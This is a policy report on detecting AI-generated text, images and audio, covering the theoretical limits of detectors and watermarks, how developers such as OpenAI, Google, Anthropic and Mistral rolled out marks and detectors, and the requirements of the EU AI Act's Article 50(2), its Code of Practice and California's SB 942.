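*Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), a Microsoft report, evaluates signed metadata, watermarks and fingerprints (compact descriptions of a file used to find close copies) for images, audio and video. It concludes that no method can prevent digital deception on its own, according to Microsoft's *A new study explores how AI shapes what you can trust online*. Any test that an image generator must pass before release should therefore cover the combination of methods its developer offers.

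### Theoretical limits

Two correct results from 2023 are often taken to show that reliable detection is impossible, but each depends on assumptions that matter for a release condition.

Sadasivan and colleagues considered the best possible detector, whose performance is limited by the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI-generated text. TV is the largest difference, across all possible sets of texts, between the share of AI output that falls in a set and the share of human writing that does. It is 0 if the two kinds of text are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap. Any detector flags some set of texts, so its detection rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. If TV is 0.1, a detector with a false positive rate of 1% can catch at most 11% of AI text.

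*Decoding the AI Pen* (2024) gives the bound in its general form:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

A detector's AUROC is the chance that it scores a random AI text higher than a random human one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The highest AUROC any detector can reach depends on the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of AI and human text, which is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. The limit is about 0.6 when TV is 0.1 and 0.995 when TV is 0.9.

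TV's size does not follow from the theorem. Sadasivan and colleagues offered some evidence that TV shrinks as models improve, but it cannot have shrunk very far. In Desai and colleagues' test, Gemini caught 97% of AI texts and flagged 0.01% of human ones, which is possible only if TV is at least about 0.97 for texts of that kind. A watermark also increases TV for anyone who holds the key. The limit may become serious for unwatermarked text that imitates a particular person, which classifiers already miss more often.

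*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) adds that the limit applies to a single sample. As long as the two kinds of text differ at all, enough samples will separate them. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* makes the same criticism of the impossibility result. Suppose a phrase appears in 55% of a model's posts and 45% of people's. One post is almost no evidence of who wrote it. Among 400 independent posts from one account, a bot would use the phrase about 220 times and a person about 180, give or take 10, so a cut-off at 200 would classify about 98% of accounts correctly. Combining samples this way helps a platform looking for automated accounts more than a teacher with one essay.

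The second result is about watermarks. In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proved that, under two assumptions, an attacker with realistic computing power can remove any watermark without making the content noticeably worse. The first assumption is that the attacker can judge the quality of a response. The second is that the attacker can make small changes that often preserve that quality and that eventually lead to a wide range of other good responses. The attacker doesn't need the key, or a model as capable as the one that produced the text. The researchers also removed three text watermarks and two image watermarks with only minor loss of quality.

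For a school essay, the first assumption is plausible, since a student only needs another essay that would get the same grade. The second is harder to verify. *Sandcastles in the Storm* (2025), which revisits the proof, explains that a series of small changes must be able to turn any good response into any other. Zhang and colleagues think both assumptions will become easier to satisfy as models improve.

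Even if they are right, a removable watermark can still be useful. Zhang and colleagues say it can make cheating and misinformation more expensive or inconvenient, though it will not stop a determined attacker. Someone who pastes a chatbot's answer into an essay is usually not a determined attacker. The theorem therefore undermines Knott and colleagues' hopes of detecting organised disinformation much more than their hopes of detecting AI-written homework.

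### Open-weight models

*Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) calls watermarks that are added by code inapplicable to open-weight models, because users can remove the code.

One answer is a licence that requires users to keep the watermark on. This could work for companies that offer the model to the public, because a regulator can identify them, request some output and check it. For private users, a licence is close to unenforceable. If a user switches the watermark off, the text looks just like text that never had one, so the breach leaves no evidence. Dathathri and colleagues also acknowledge that it is difficult to enforce watermarks on models run in so many places. The case for licences rests on reasoning like this rather than on measurements of how many users comply.

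The other answer is to train the watermark into the model's weights, so that it appears no matter what code the user runs. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) tested several such schemes and concluded that none was durable enough. Nearly all survived quantization, a common way of compressing a model to run on cheaper hardware, but none survived full further training on ordinary web text. This is a serious weakness, because people routinely train open-weight models further for harmless reasons, such as adapting them to a company's documents.

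Researchers have made some progress since then. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* presents a watermark that survives when the model is combined with others, a process that had erased an earlier kind. The watermark in *OpenStamp* (2026) held up better than three rivals after further training, but all four weakened. That experiment used Llama 2, a model from 2023, so it is unclear how well the result applies to today's much larger models.

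A classifier can detect text that carries no watermark. Although Pangram missed most of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, the classifier that Nakajima and Mizuno trained on Muse-Glimmer's own output caught 97.4% of them. Meta could have built a similar classifier before publishing the model. It is less clear how long one would keep working, because users can retrain the model and change its vocabulary, and classifiers failed when the vocabulary changed a lot. Still, for an open-weight text model, a classifier is currently a better basis for a release condition than a watermark.

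### A fair standard

Regulators should set a maximum false positive rate before comparing detection rates. Jabarian and Imas call such a limit a policy cap, and used 0.5%. That seems too lenient for a tool that anyone can use on anyone's writing, since it allows 50 false flags per 10,000 human essays. A cap of 0.1% is more defensible, and the best text classifiers appear to meet it already. To show this with reasonable confidence, a developer would need to test about 3,000 human texts and get no false flags. It would need about 3,000 texts for each language or group of writers that the regulator wants to check separately, or about 72,000 to cover the EU's 24 official languages. Collecting them would be a small burden for a company that trains models on much of the internet.

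The required detection rate should apply to unedited output above a minimum length, such as the 200 tokens in the EU's code. A minimum detection rate of 95% at the 0.1% cap on false positives looks achievable for English prose, given the results for classifiers, but OpenAI's text watermark would fall short of it in Spanish. The developer could add a classifier, provided the two tools together stay under the cap. Code and short factual answers need a lower minimum rate or none.

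A detector should also be allowed to return no result. Dathathri and colleagues found that a watermark detector can keep its error rates low if it returns no result for uncertain texts. The developer would have to publish how often this happens, because a detector that almost never returns a result could pass any accuracy test.

Knott and colleagues wanted detectors to be reliable "in the current adversarial context". A fair version of that requirement would cover changes that ordinary users make, such as rewording some of the text, or compressing a picture and taking a screenshot of it. It should also cover the settings that customers can change. Anthropic warns, for instance, that text from one of its older models may not reliably carry the watermark under some settings. Developers of open-weight models could fairly be held responsible for the model as published and for small changes such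 as quantization, but not for everything that others later do to it.

The developer would have to repeat the test at each release, when the detector's accuracy is most likely to drop sharply. A classifier trained on recent versions may also miss text from older ones that people still use, so the test should include the developer's earlier models.

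## Whether developers build detectors unless they have to

A law requiring detectors would add little if developers supplied good ones anyway. In July 2023, Knott and colleagues hoped that companies would compete to build the best detectors. As a test of that hope, the table compares a date by which people were already using each company's generator with the date the company let outsiders check its output.

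| Generator | In use by | Selected outsiders could check | Anyone could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI), text | January 2023 | From October 2026 | January to July 2023 only |
| DALL·E 2 and its successors (OpenAI), images | 2022 | From 2024 | Metadata from 2024, watermark from May 2026 |
| Google's image generators | 2023 | From 2025 or earlier | In Gemini before October 2026, on a separate website since then |
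| Claude (Anthropic), text | Before August 2026 | Between August and December 2026 | Not by 3 December 2026 |
| Vibe (Mistral), text | Before December 2026 | From 2 December 2026 | From 2 December 2026 |

In every row the generator came first, and some of the gaps are much longer than they look from the dates. Anthropic and the French developer Mistral had offered models for years before they watermarked any text. The comparison leaves out xAI, Midjourney and the leading Chinese developers, whose practices may be quite different.

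It also leaves out independent companies such as Pangram and GPTZero, whose classifiers work without the developer's help. So the market did produce detectors, some of them good. But those companies make money from detectors that work, while a chatbot company may lose customers if it releases one.

### OpenAI's classifier

On 31 January 2023, after schools had spent weeks discussing ChatGPT, OpenAI released a free online classifier that estimated whether an AI model had written a text. O'Brien and Gecker (2023) of the Associated Press described it as an attempt to curb OpenAI's reputation for helping students cheat.

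OpenAI was open about how weak the tool was. According to OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023), it caught 26% of the AI-written texts in a set of difficult English examples and wrongly flagged 9% of the human-written ones. If a school had used it on 1,000 essays, 100 of them written by models, at those rates it would have caught 26 of the 100 and wrongly flagged 81 of the 900 human-written essays, so about three in four flags would have been false. Ordinary essays may have been easier to classify than the test set. OpenAI also warned that the tool was very unreliable on texts under 1,000 characters and advised against basing decisions mainly on it.

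OpenAI withdrew the classifier on 20 July 2023 because of its low accuracy. It did not offer outsiders another way to check text until October 2026.

OpenAI released a detector quickly under pressure from schools, which is a point in favour of market incentives. But the detector was not good, and nothing obliged OpenAI to replace it. The task was harder than in 2019, because OpenAI's earlier detector had to recognise only GPT-2's output, while the 2023 classifier had to recognise text from several companies' models. Under Knott and colleagues' proposal, OpenAI would have had to recognise only text from its own models.

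### The watermark that OpenAI kept back

OpenAI also had a text watermark. In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that employees had been debating it for about two years and that it had been ready for about a year. "It's just a matter of pressing a button," one person told the newspaper, in a passage that OODA Loop's *There’s a Tool to Catch Students Cheating With ChatGPT* reproduces. If the report is right, the watermark was ready at about the time OpenAI withdrew its classifier.

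The Journal also obtained the results of two surveys that OpenAI ran in April 2023, which Willison (2024) quoted on his blog. In a worldwide survey, people supported the idea of an AI detection tool by four to one. In a survey of ChatGPT users, 69% thought that technology for detecting cheating would lead to false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had watermarks and a rival did not.

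The two results are compatible. Watermarks mostly benefit people such as teachers and editors, who may not be customers, while users bear the risk of being falsely accused. A company that listened mainly to its customers would therefore supply less detection than the public wanted.

The 30% figure is a poor estimate of what OpenAI stood to lose. People are often bad at predicting their own behaviour, and they can use a product less without leaving it. If 30% of users cut their use by a third, total use would fall by a tenth. But even a tenth would be a serious loss to accept for other people's benefit.

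After the Journal's report, OpenAI confirmed that the watermark existed and explained its caution, in reasons summarised by The Decoder (2024). The detector still worked well after small changes such as paraphrasing, but users could defeat it by translating the text, having another model rewrite it, or inserting special characters between words and then removing them. OpenAI called such evasion "trivial". It also worried that the watermark could be unfair to non-native English speakers who used ChatGPT to improve their writing.

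Both concerns were legitimate, but evasion is a weaker reason to release nothing, because many students would not try to disguise a chatbot's answer.

Columbia Journalism Review contrasted the unreleased watermark with the voluntary commitments that OpenAI, Google and other companies made at the White House in the summer of 2023. But those commitments did not cover text, as Knott and colleagues had complained, so withholding a text watermark did not break them. This shows a weakness of voluntary commitments, which companies can word to exclude whatever they would find most burdensome.

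### OpenAI's change of course

OpenAI acted sooner on images. In 2024 it began attaching signed metadata to pictures from DALL·E 3 and offered a research preview of an image classifier. On 19 May 2026 it adopted SynthID, Google's watermark, for images and opened a preview of its public checking page. It added audio on 31 July. By early December, the page also accepted PDFs, but not plain text.

On 31 July 2026, OpenAI said in *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) that it was still working to extend its marks to text "as standards and tooling continue to mature". The EU's marking duty took effect two days later. On 5 October, OpenAI announced a new text watermark, textGrain, which it attributed to the EU law.

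Fan (2026), in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, interviewed the first author of the textGrain paper for a Chinese newspaper and reported the watermark's detection rate on 400-token passages. Replacing 10% of the words with synonyms lowered the rate from 92% to 66%, and replacing 25% lowered it to 17%. OpenAI had therefore not solved the problem it gave as a reason for caution in 2024, and the law had changed more than the technology had. Rewriting still defeated the watermark, and people who used ChatGPT to polish their English could still end up with marked text.

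OpenAI turned the watermark on by default only in the EU, where the law required a mark. It said that starting in one region gave it "room to learn from real-world use and feedback" (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*). Caution might well explain why OpenAI started with one region, but its choice of the EU also suggests that developers act when the law requires it.

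OpenAI kept the text detector off the public web, citing the risk of missed watermarks and false positives. In 2023 it had publicly released a much less accurate classifier to learn whether imperfect tools were useful, and that experience may have made it more cautious. Alternatively, errors may matter more now, since a school is likely to give more weight to a watermark result from the company that made the model than to a classifier's guess.

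### Google's early marks and late website

Google is the best example for people who think market incentives are enough. It introduced its SynthID watermark for images in 2023, before the EU passed its AI Act, and later extended it to other media. The Decoder reported that Google added the watermark to Gemini's text and published the method as open-source software. According to Information Age, by August 2026 Google was watermarking most of the text, images, audio and video its models generated.

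Google took longer to let outsiders read the marks. It tested its SynthID Detector website with selected users for more than a year before opening it to everyone on 7 October 2026 (Simons, 2026, *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*). Before then, people could ask Gemini to check a file, but it could detect only Google's own watermarks. The website also detects SynthID watermarks from OpenAI, the chipmaker Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao, and Google says Apple's will follow soon.

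This is fairly close to the single tool that Knott and colleagues wanted for checking the output of all the popular models. An editor with a suspicious photograph can now use one website where she previously needed at least two. But the website requires a Google, Apple or OpenAI login, which may put off a journalist with a leaked recording. It checks pictures, video and audio but not text, so it does not help a teacher with an essay.

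Publishing the text watermark as open-source software did not let her check Gemini's text either. Other developers can use the software to mark their own models' output, but only someone with Google's secret key can recognise Google's marks.

Google objected to the EU's requirement for free detectors, but opened one to everyone two months after the EU's marking duty took effect. It is hard to tell whether Google did so to comply or because a shared website makes SynthID more attractive to other companies. The law explains less of Google's work on the watermark itself, which it developed and used widely before the duty applied.

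InfoQ (2026) reported that Meta, too, attaches signed metadata to synthetic media, so outsiders can check some of its images without a special tool from Meta. The metadata does not help them check plain text from Meta's open-weight models.

### Anthropic and Mistral

Anthropic said in August 2026 that it was watermarking text to comply with the EU AI Act. It first disclosed the change on a help page, which the law firm Barnes & Thornburg took as a sign that the watermark was a compliance measure and not a new feature. Most companies give more publicity to features they expect customers to want.

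Anthropic's detector came later than its marks on Claude's output. On 11 August, when *Anthropic To Mark Claude Text & Files Under EU AI Act Code* (Southern, 2026) covered the plan, Anthropic had not published any detection tools. Three days later it promised a detection service "soon". By 3 December, it was offering the service only in private preview, to eligible organisations and to some businesses that needed to check their own Claude output. Everyone else could use a free tool to check files for signed metadata, but could not check text. *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (Stellman, 2026) gives readers a small web page for trying out the principle of detection, because most of them cannot test Claude's real watermark.

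Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026 with a watermark but no public text detector. The model would satisfy a rule that required only marking before release, but not the rule that Knott and colleagues proposed, because parents and ordinary readers cannot use the detector.

Anthropic moved quickly once it decided to watermark. By 3 December, less than four months after the announcement, the watermark covered 19 models, including some that Anthropic had released long before the law took effect. Google had published the underlying method in 2024, so Anthropic could probably have watermarked Claude's text much earlier, although adapting the method to its own systems must have taken some work.

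Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic applied the watermark worldwide because, it said, it did not yet have a durable way to limit it to one region. Teachers in Brazil or Canada may therefore benefit from a European law if Anthropic gives them access to the detector. But the benefit depends on Anthropic's technical arrangements, and the company has said it will keep looking at alternatives.

Mistral released its marking system and its detector on the same day, 2 December 2026. Mistral's *Content authenticity and detection tools for generative AI transparency* describes a public page and an API that check for watermarks and signed metadata. Marking is always on in Vibe, Mistral's assistant, even for most models made by other companies. It is off by default for customers who use the API or Studio, Mistral's platform for building applications, because Mistral says some of them may want to use their own marking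 system.

Mistral is the only company in the table that currently lets anyone check text for its watermark. Its business is much smaller than Google's or OpenAI's, which makes it harder for larger companies to argue that a public text detector is impractical, but this does not prove that offering one is wise. Mistral warns that its detector can miss marked text and flag unmarked text, and that it may flag a whole document when AI generated only part of it. The announcement includes no error rates, so a teacher who uses the detector cannot tell how much weight to give the result.

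The API setting also leaves a gap. If the maker of a homework helper leaves marking off, the public page will find no mark in an essay the app writes. OpenAI's business customers can also choose to leave marking off.

### What a company gains and loses

The survey of ChatGPT users asked what they would do if ChatGPT had watermarks and a rival did not. How many users a company would lose by adding watermarks depends on what its competitors do. If every chatbot marked its text, a student could not escape the watermark by switching to another one, so each company would have less reason to fear losing users. Each company may therefore prefer to wait for the others, even if all of them could accept a common rule.

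Willison made a similar point in 2024. He argued that with several good chatbots available, watermarking was ineffective because cheats could use an unmarked one, and that it put the company using it at a competitive disadvantage. A law covering all the major services can reduce both problems, but it cannot remove them while people can run unmarked open-weight models at home, or while a company watermarks its text in some countries but not in others.

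Claude's users soon faced much the same situation that OpenAI's survey had described. In August 2026 Anthropic began rolling out a watermark that they could not turn off, while ChatGPT's text had none until October, and then only in the EU by default. TechRadar's *‘New models will mark AI-generated content from day one’* included a prediction that Claude was "about to start hemorrhaging customers". Figures on how many customers left would be much better evidence than the prediction or the survey. Google had been watermarking Gemini's text for about two years, and its live test found no significant difference in users' ratings. Most users may not mind a watermark, or few may have noticed this one.

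Concern about reputation can push a company toward building detectors or away from it. In 2023 OpenAI wanted to look less like a company that did students' homework for them. In 2026 Anthropic had to defend its watermark against writers who disliked it on principle. Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026) argues that a writing tool should not sacrifice any clarity or quality to embed clues about where the text came from. Evidence that most readers notice no difference does not answer that objection.

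Watermarking can also serve developers' own interests. A company that gathers training data from the internet may want to use watermarks to filter out its own models' output. A watermark can also pass from one model to another during distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on an existing model's output. The company that owns the original model could then check a competitor's product for the watermark to find out whether the competitor had copied its model.

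These are good reasons for a company to watermark its text, but they give it little reason to offer the public a detector. It can clean its training data by running the check privately. If it wants to catch a competitor, it may even prefer to keep the detector secret, because the competitor could use a public one to filter out marked text before training. Market incentives could therefore lead every major developer to watermark its text without giving teachers a way to check essays.

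A public text detector also creates problems for the company that a private one does not. The company shares the blame when the detector wrongly flags a student's work, and people trying to evade detection can use it too. OpenAI limits how often customers can query even its image and audio checks, to prevent misuse. A public detector earns a company mainly goodwill, since OpenAI, Google and Mistral don't charge the public for theirs.

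Demand from business customers is another incentive, but much of that demand exists because of regulation. A company that publishes AI-generated material in the EU may have its own transparency duties and will want a supplier that helps it comply. OpenAI and Mistral both present their optional marking partly as a service to such customers, and Anthropic gives some of them access to its detector.

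### Before and after the EU's law

The EU passed its AI Act in 2024, and the Act's duty to mark AI-generated content took effect on 2 August 2026. OpenAI's classifier and the first version of SynthID came before the Act, so developers sometimes act without a legal duty. Neither tool gave the public what Knott and colleagues wanted. The classifier was inaccurate and was available for less than six months, and most people could not check for SynthID watermarks until much later.

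The steps that companies took between 2024 and August 2026 are harder to interpret. Google began watermarking Gemini's text then, and OpenAI added signed metadata to its images. When OpenAI adopted SynthID in May 2026, it spoke of building trust online and did not mention the law. But the duty was 75 days away, and the EU had already consulted companies on a draft of its code. OpenAI announced its support for the code on 11 June, soon after the final version appeared, in *Supporting Europe’s work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026). A company preparing for the code would probably have considered it when deciding how to mark its images. Still, OpenAI had been adding metadata to images for about two years, so it might have adopted SynthID anyway.

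Claude, ChatGPT and Vibe all got text watermarks within four months after the duty took effect. Anthropic and OpenAI said they were acting to comply with the law, and Mistral cited it among its reasons. Euronews' *EU compliance, delivered globally* (2026) also attributed Anthropic's worldwide change to the EU's rules. Technical progress may have helped, since textGrain was new, but it does not explain why all three companies launched then, two years after Google had published a method that anyone could use.

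Market incentives therefore seem to have worked better for images and audio than for text. Users lose little if a picture carries an invisible watermark, and many want to show where a picture came from. People who pass off a chatbot's writing as their own have a reason to avoid one that watermarks its text, and OpenAI's survey suggests that many other users disliked the idea too. Voluntary action has thus served the teacher worst, although she can now use independent classifiers instead.

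The law has done more to get developers to mark their models' output than to get them to open detectors to the public. OpenAI kept its watermark switched off, which protected ChatGPT from losing users to rivals that didn't mark their output. If Knott and colleagues' rule had been in force in 2023, OpenAI could not have launched its next model without a working detector, and switching on the watermark might have been the quickest way to get one.

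## What the law requires when a model is released

No law in the EU, California, China or India makes a developer prove to a regulator that its detector works before it releases a model. The EU comes closest to what Knott and colleagues proposed in 2023, because a company there must have a mark and a detector ready when it puts a generative AI system on the market. California requires free public detectors, but only for images, audio and video from popular systems. China and India require marks and labels and leave most detection to online platforms.

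### Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act

Article 50(2) requires providers of AI systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-generated or manipulated. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, but only "as far as this is technically feasible" (quoted in Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Providers may take into account the type of content, the cost and the state of the art.

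According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a company breaks the law if it marks its output but gives nobody the means to detect the mark. The detector must also give a result that a person can understand and be available to the people who may come across the content. This is the Commission's interpretation of the article, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding one.

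A method is technically feasible if companies could use it with existing technology. A provider is not excused because it lacks the skill or money itself, though the general cost of a method can count against requiring it. Providers don't have to adopt experimental techniques from new research, but they must update their methods as accepted practice improves.

This limit departs sharply from the 2023 proposal, because a company may release a model with the best detection method available even if no detector is reliable. That is more workable, but a weak detector can then be lawful, and the article does not specify how weak. For example, OpenAI's text watermark has a detection rate of about 70% in Spanish, and a lawyer could not tell from the article alone whether that is enough.

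Providers must meet the duty by the time they put the system on the market and keep meeting it while the system remains on sale or in use there. No authority approves the detector beforehand. National regulators can intervene afterwards, as can the Commission's AI Office when the same company makes both the system and the general-purpose model behind it. The company therefore decides for itself whether its detector is good enough, and risks a fine if it is wrong.

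The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage gives the higher figure when turnover is above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €100 billion could be fined up to €3 billion. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is whichever figure is lower, so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million would face at most €60,000.

### Systems, models and exempt content

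The duty applies to foreign companies that offer a system in the EU or whose system's output is used there. According to the European Commission, the rule should not cover a foreign company just because its system's output reaches the EU by accident or without its permission.

Article 50(2) covers AI systems, such as chatbots and image generators, not the models inside them. Open-source systems have to comply too. A developer that publishes only a model's weights has no duty under the article, though the Commission encourages such developers to build in marking. If another company turns those weights into a public chatbot, that company becomes the provider and must mark the chatbot's text.

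This puts the duty on the companies best able to carry it out, since whoever runs a model can add a watermark to its output. But it omits a requirement that Knott and colleagues proposed in 2023, that the developer of a general-purpose model for public use have a detector, whoever runs the model. Under EU law, a student can download open weights, generate an essay on a laptop and hand in the unmarked text without any company breaking Article 50(2).

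Companies also have limited room to postpone the duty by calling a launch a test. The law exempts research and testing done before a system goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions.

Outputs that need no mark include computer code, very short outputs such as single words and image captions, and some internal technical documents that never leave a company. Providers also need not mark standard edits or changes that keep the substance of the user's material. The guidelines give grammar correction and translation as examples. Summaries need a mark, and so do rewrites that change the style, structure and meaning of a text.

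The law exempts translation, so if a student writes an essay in Polish and has Claude translate it into English, Anthropic does not have to mark the result. Marking such translations is one of the most criticised effects of text watermarks. But the article does not forbid marking more than it requires, and Claude's watermark is especially strong in translations. Leaving translations unmarked would be fairer to the student, but Anthropic would need a way to recognise a real translation.

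The student has no duty to label the essay in either case, because the labelling rules for deployers do not apply to personal uses, and the European Commission lists homework as one. The same goes for someone who makes a fake video of a politician as a private individual and posts it on social media. Platforms that only pass content on have no duty under Article 50 either, though other EU rules may apply to them. In these cases the teacher and the voter depend entirely on the provider's mark and detector.

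### Dates for new and existing systems

A system that first went on the EU market on or after 2 August 2026 had to comply from its first day. Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added this four-month transition by amending the AI Act, and appeared in the Official Journal nine days before the duty began.

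The European Commission's guidance also came late. The Commission approved the text on 20 July, but its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) states that the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption in all language versions. Providers that launched a system in August therefore had to rely on guidance that had no official standing yet.

Nearly every chatbot in use in the summer of 2026 was an existing system. An essay that a student generated in July never needs a mark, because the duty does not cover content made before 2 August. If the student used an older chatbot in October, the provider could still lawfully leave the text unmarked. Since 2 December, providers of older chatbots have had to mark their text too. Mistral released its marking tools and detector on the day the transition ended.

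The EU duty applies to any system on the market, whenever it was released, including a chatbot from 2023. In this respect EU law goes further than the 2023 proposal, which did not settle how to treat existing models.

It was unclear whether an old chatbot counted as a new system when a company put a new model into it. Because the Act regulates systems, the company could argue that the chatbot was still the same system and had until December to comply. The question no longer affects the deadline, but it could come up again if the EU tightens the rules for new systems only.

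### Marks under the Code of Practice

Article 50(2) is short, and most of the practical detail is in the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which the Commission published on 10 June 2026. Dino Pedreschi, who co-wrote the 2023 proposal, was a vice-chair of the group that drafted the half of the Code for providers. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that companies can use the Code to demonstrate compliance. Signing is voluntary, and the law firm Slaughter and May (2026) pointed out that following the Code does not guarantee compliance.

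Signatories must mark images, audio, video and text in files such as PDFs with both signed, time-stamped metadata and an invisible watermark. The drafters required both because they thought no single method could yet meet all four of the Act's requirements. A company may use one method instead if it can prove to regulators that the method does at least as well. One mark is also enough for a closed device, such as a car's navigation system, if its output cannot leave the device.

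Plain text cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and only when it is longer than 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words). That threshold fits the technology fairly well, because shorter passages give a watermark detector too few tokens to count. But many exam answers and most social media posts are under 200 tokens, so a platform looking for automated accounts will find few watermarks in plain text.

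Signatories may keep output logs but cannot rely on them alone. Those that keep logs must record only the output, delete it when no longer needed, and give users control over what the logs store.

The drafts were stricter than the final version in places. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), the first draft required logs or fingerprints where necessary, and the second required images, audio and video to carry a watermark that anyone could read. Slaughter and May noted that the first draft also tried to impose firm duties on signatories that develop models. Those duties became recommendations in the final version, in line with the Act, which regulates only systems.

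In one of its recommendations, the Code encourages model developers to provide a detector for a model's output before they put the model on the market. If the drafters had written "will" instead of "encouraged", signatories would have accepted something very close to the rule Knott and colleagues proposed in 2023, but the drafters could hardly have done that without going beyond the Act.

Signatories must forbid users from removing the metadata, but developers of open-source systems need only describe leaving it in place as good practice in their documentation, which is unlikely to stop a determined forger. Slaughter and May thought it unclear who would be liable if a forger removed the marks from a deepfake and spread it online, even if the provider had marked it robustly.

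### Detectors under the Code of Practice

Every mark must have a matching detector. If the general public may see a system's output, they must be able to use the detector for free. If the detector is expensive to run, a provider with fewer than a million monthly users may charge a reasonable fee to people who submit very large numbers of requests. Even then, regulators, police, the media, fact-checkers, researchers, educational institutions and civil society organisations must get free and unlimited access.

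The Code makes a major exception for plain text. Signatories may restrict a text watermark detector to verified experts because its results are less reliable and could mislead people. The restriction is supposed to last only until better detectors become standard, but the Code sets no date. Parents and ordinary readers may therefore have no access to the kind of detector that Knott and colleagues most wanted in 2023.

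Teachers are in a better position, at least on paper, because the Code lists educational organisations among the experts who must get access if they have a legitimate need. OpenAI, a signatory, still limits its text detector to institutions that study watermarking. That is hard to reconcile with the list, unless checking a student's essay is not a legitimate need. The Code does not define the term, so a school that OpenAI turned away could reasonably ask a regulator whether checking essays qualifies.

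Classifiers are optional because the drafters did not consider them mature enough to meet the Act's requirements. That judgment looks too pessimistic for English text, given Pangram's results in Desai and colleagues' test. Still, classifiers can fail suddenly when a new model appears, which is a reason to require a watermark as well. Unlike the Code, the 2023 proposal would have let a developer with an excellent classifier release its model without a watermark.

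Signatories must delete submitted content as soon as the check is over and may not keep an exact copy. The final Code encourages but does not require companies to let people submit something that does not reveal the content's meaning. It also drops the draft's requirement for watermarks that a detector could find in a fragment.

A company that retires a detector must replace it with one that is at least as good and can still read the old marks. If it retires the detector without a replacement, for example because it goes out of business, it must hand the detector to the authorities. The Code covers this more fully than the 2023 proposal does.

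By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make their watermark detectors work together. They can choose among several approaches:

- **A common access method.** A checking tool can send a file to the right company's detector and read the answer.
- **A signpost.** The content itself carries a public signal showing which detector to use.
- **A shared detector.** A group of companies runs one tool that recognises all their marks, and other signatories can join.
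- **Something else** that works about equally well.

This would give editors and teachers much of the benefit of the single tool that Knott and colleagues had in mind. The signpost would also keep false positives from adding up across detectors, because a tool would run only the detector that the content points to. But a shared tool can run a company's text detector for a teacher only if the company lets teachers use it.

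### Testing without a pass mark

Signatories must test their marks and detectors before they put a system on the market, and regularly afterwards. The tests must cover different lengths and kinds of content and, as far as possible, use material that was not in the system's training data. The Code thus includes the 2023 proposal's one fixed principle, that developers should test on fresh content.

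Signatories must also test what happens when people alter the content in ordinary ways, including compression, screenshots, swapped words, paraphrasing, and translation into another language and back. They must consider deliberate attempts to remove or forge a mark as well.

The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* requires signatories to demonstrate "low error rates" but sets no maximum. Signatories can use their own benchmarks until the field agrees on shared ones, and independent testing is optional. A regulator can ask for the documentation, but signatories do not have to submit it before launch.

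The detector for OpenAI's textGrain watermark usually misses it once someone has replaced a quarter of the words with synonyms. Swapping words is on the Code's list of ordinary changes, so a regulator could say that the watermark fails. OpenAI could answer that no text watermark does much better and that the law requires only what is feasible. Both positions are defensible because there is no numerical threshold or agreed test.

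### Who signed

By the end of July 2026, about 190 organisations had signed one or both halves of the Code, according to the European Commission (2026). On 21 September its list showed 95 signatories for the provider half. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral had signed. In *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Reinisch, 2026), Meta mentioned a research demo of a tool that checks whether Meta AI made an image.

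The September list did not include Amazon, Apple, xAI, Midjourney, ElevenLabs, Adobe or the Chinese developers Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek. Some of these companies make widely used image, voice or video generators, so their absence affects more than AI-generated text. Companies can sign at any time, and some may have done so since.

The law applies to companies whether or not they sign the Code of Practice, and declining to sign does not show a breach. The European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) explains that non-signatories must demonstrate compliance in another way. They may have to compare their own measures with the Code's, point by point, and can expect more requests for information. A company that signs either half of the Code must accept every commitment in that half.

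Signing mainly gives a large company predictability. It benefits the public because a signatory has made specific promises, such as free detection and meeting the February 2027 deadline. Midjourney has the same legal duty as Google to make its images detectable, but an editor who wants to know exactly what Midjourney must provide can consult only the Act and the non-binding guidelines.

### California

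Like the 2023 proposal, California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, requires developers to offer the public a free tool for checking whether their system created or altered a piece of content. The tool must accept uploaded files and links, and other software must be able to use it through an API.

The duty covers images, audio and video but not text, so it doesn't help a teacher check whether a student used AI to write an essay. It also applies only to systems with more than a million monthly visitors or users. A new company can therefore release an image generator without a detector, and needs one only if the generator passes that threshold. This spares small developers the expense, but people may already have shared millions of unmarked pictures by the time the duty begins.

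Developers must put a hidden disclosure in the content that gives the company, the system and the time of creation, as far as this is technically feasible and reasonable. The company's own detector must be able to read the disclosure. Developers must also let users add a visible label. A violation can cost $5,000, and each day counts as a separate violation. A full year of violations would cost about $1.8 million, far less than the largest possible EU fine.

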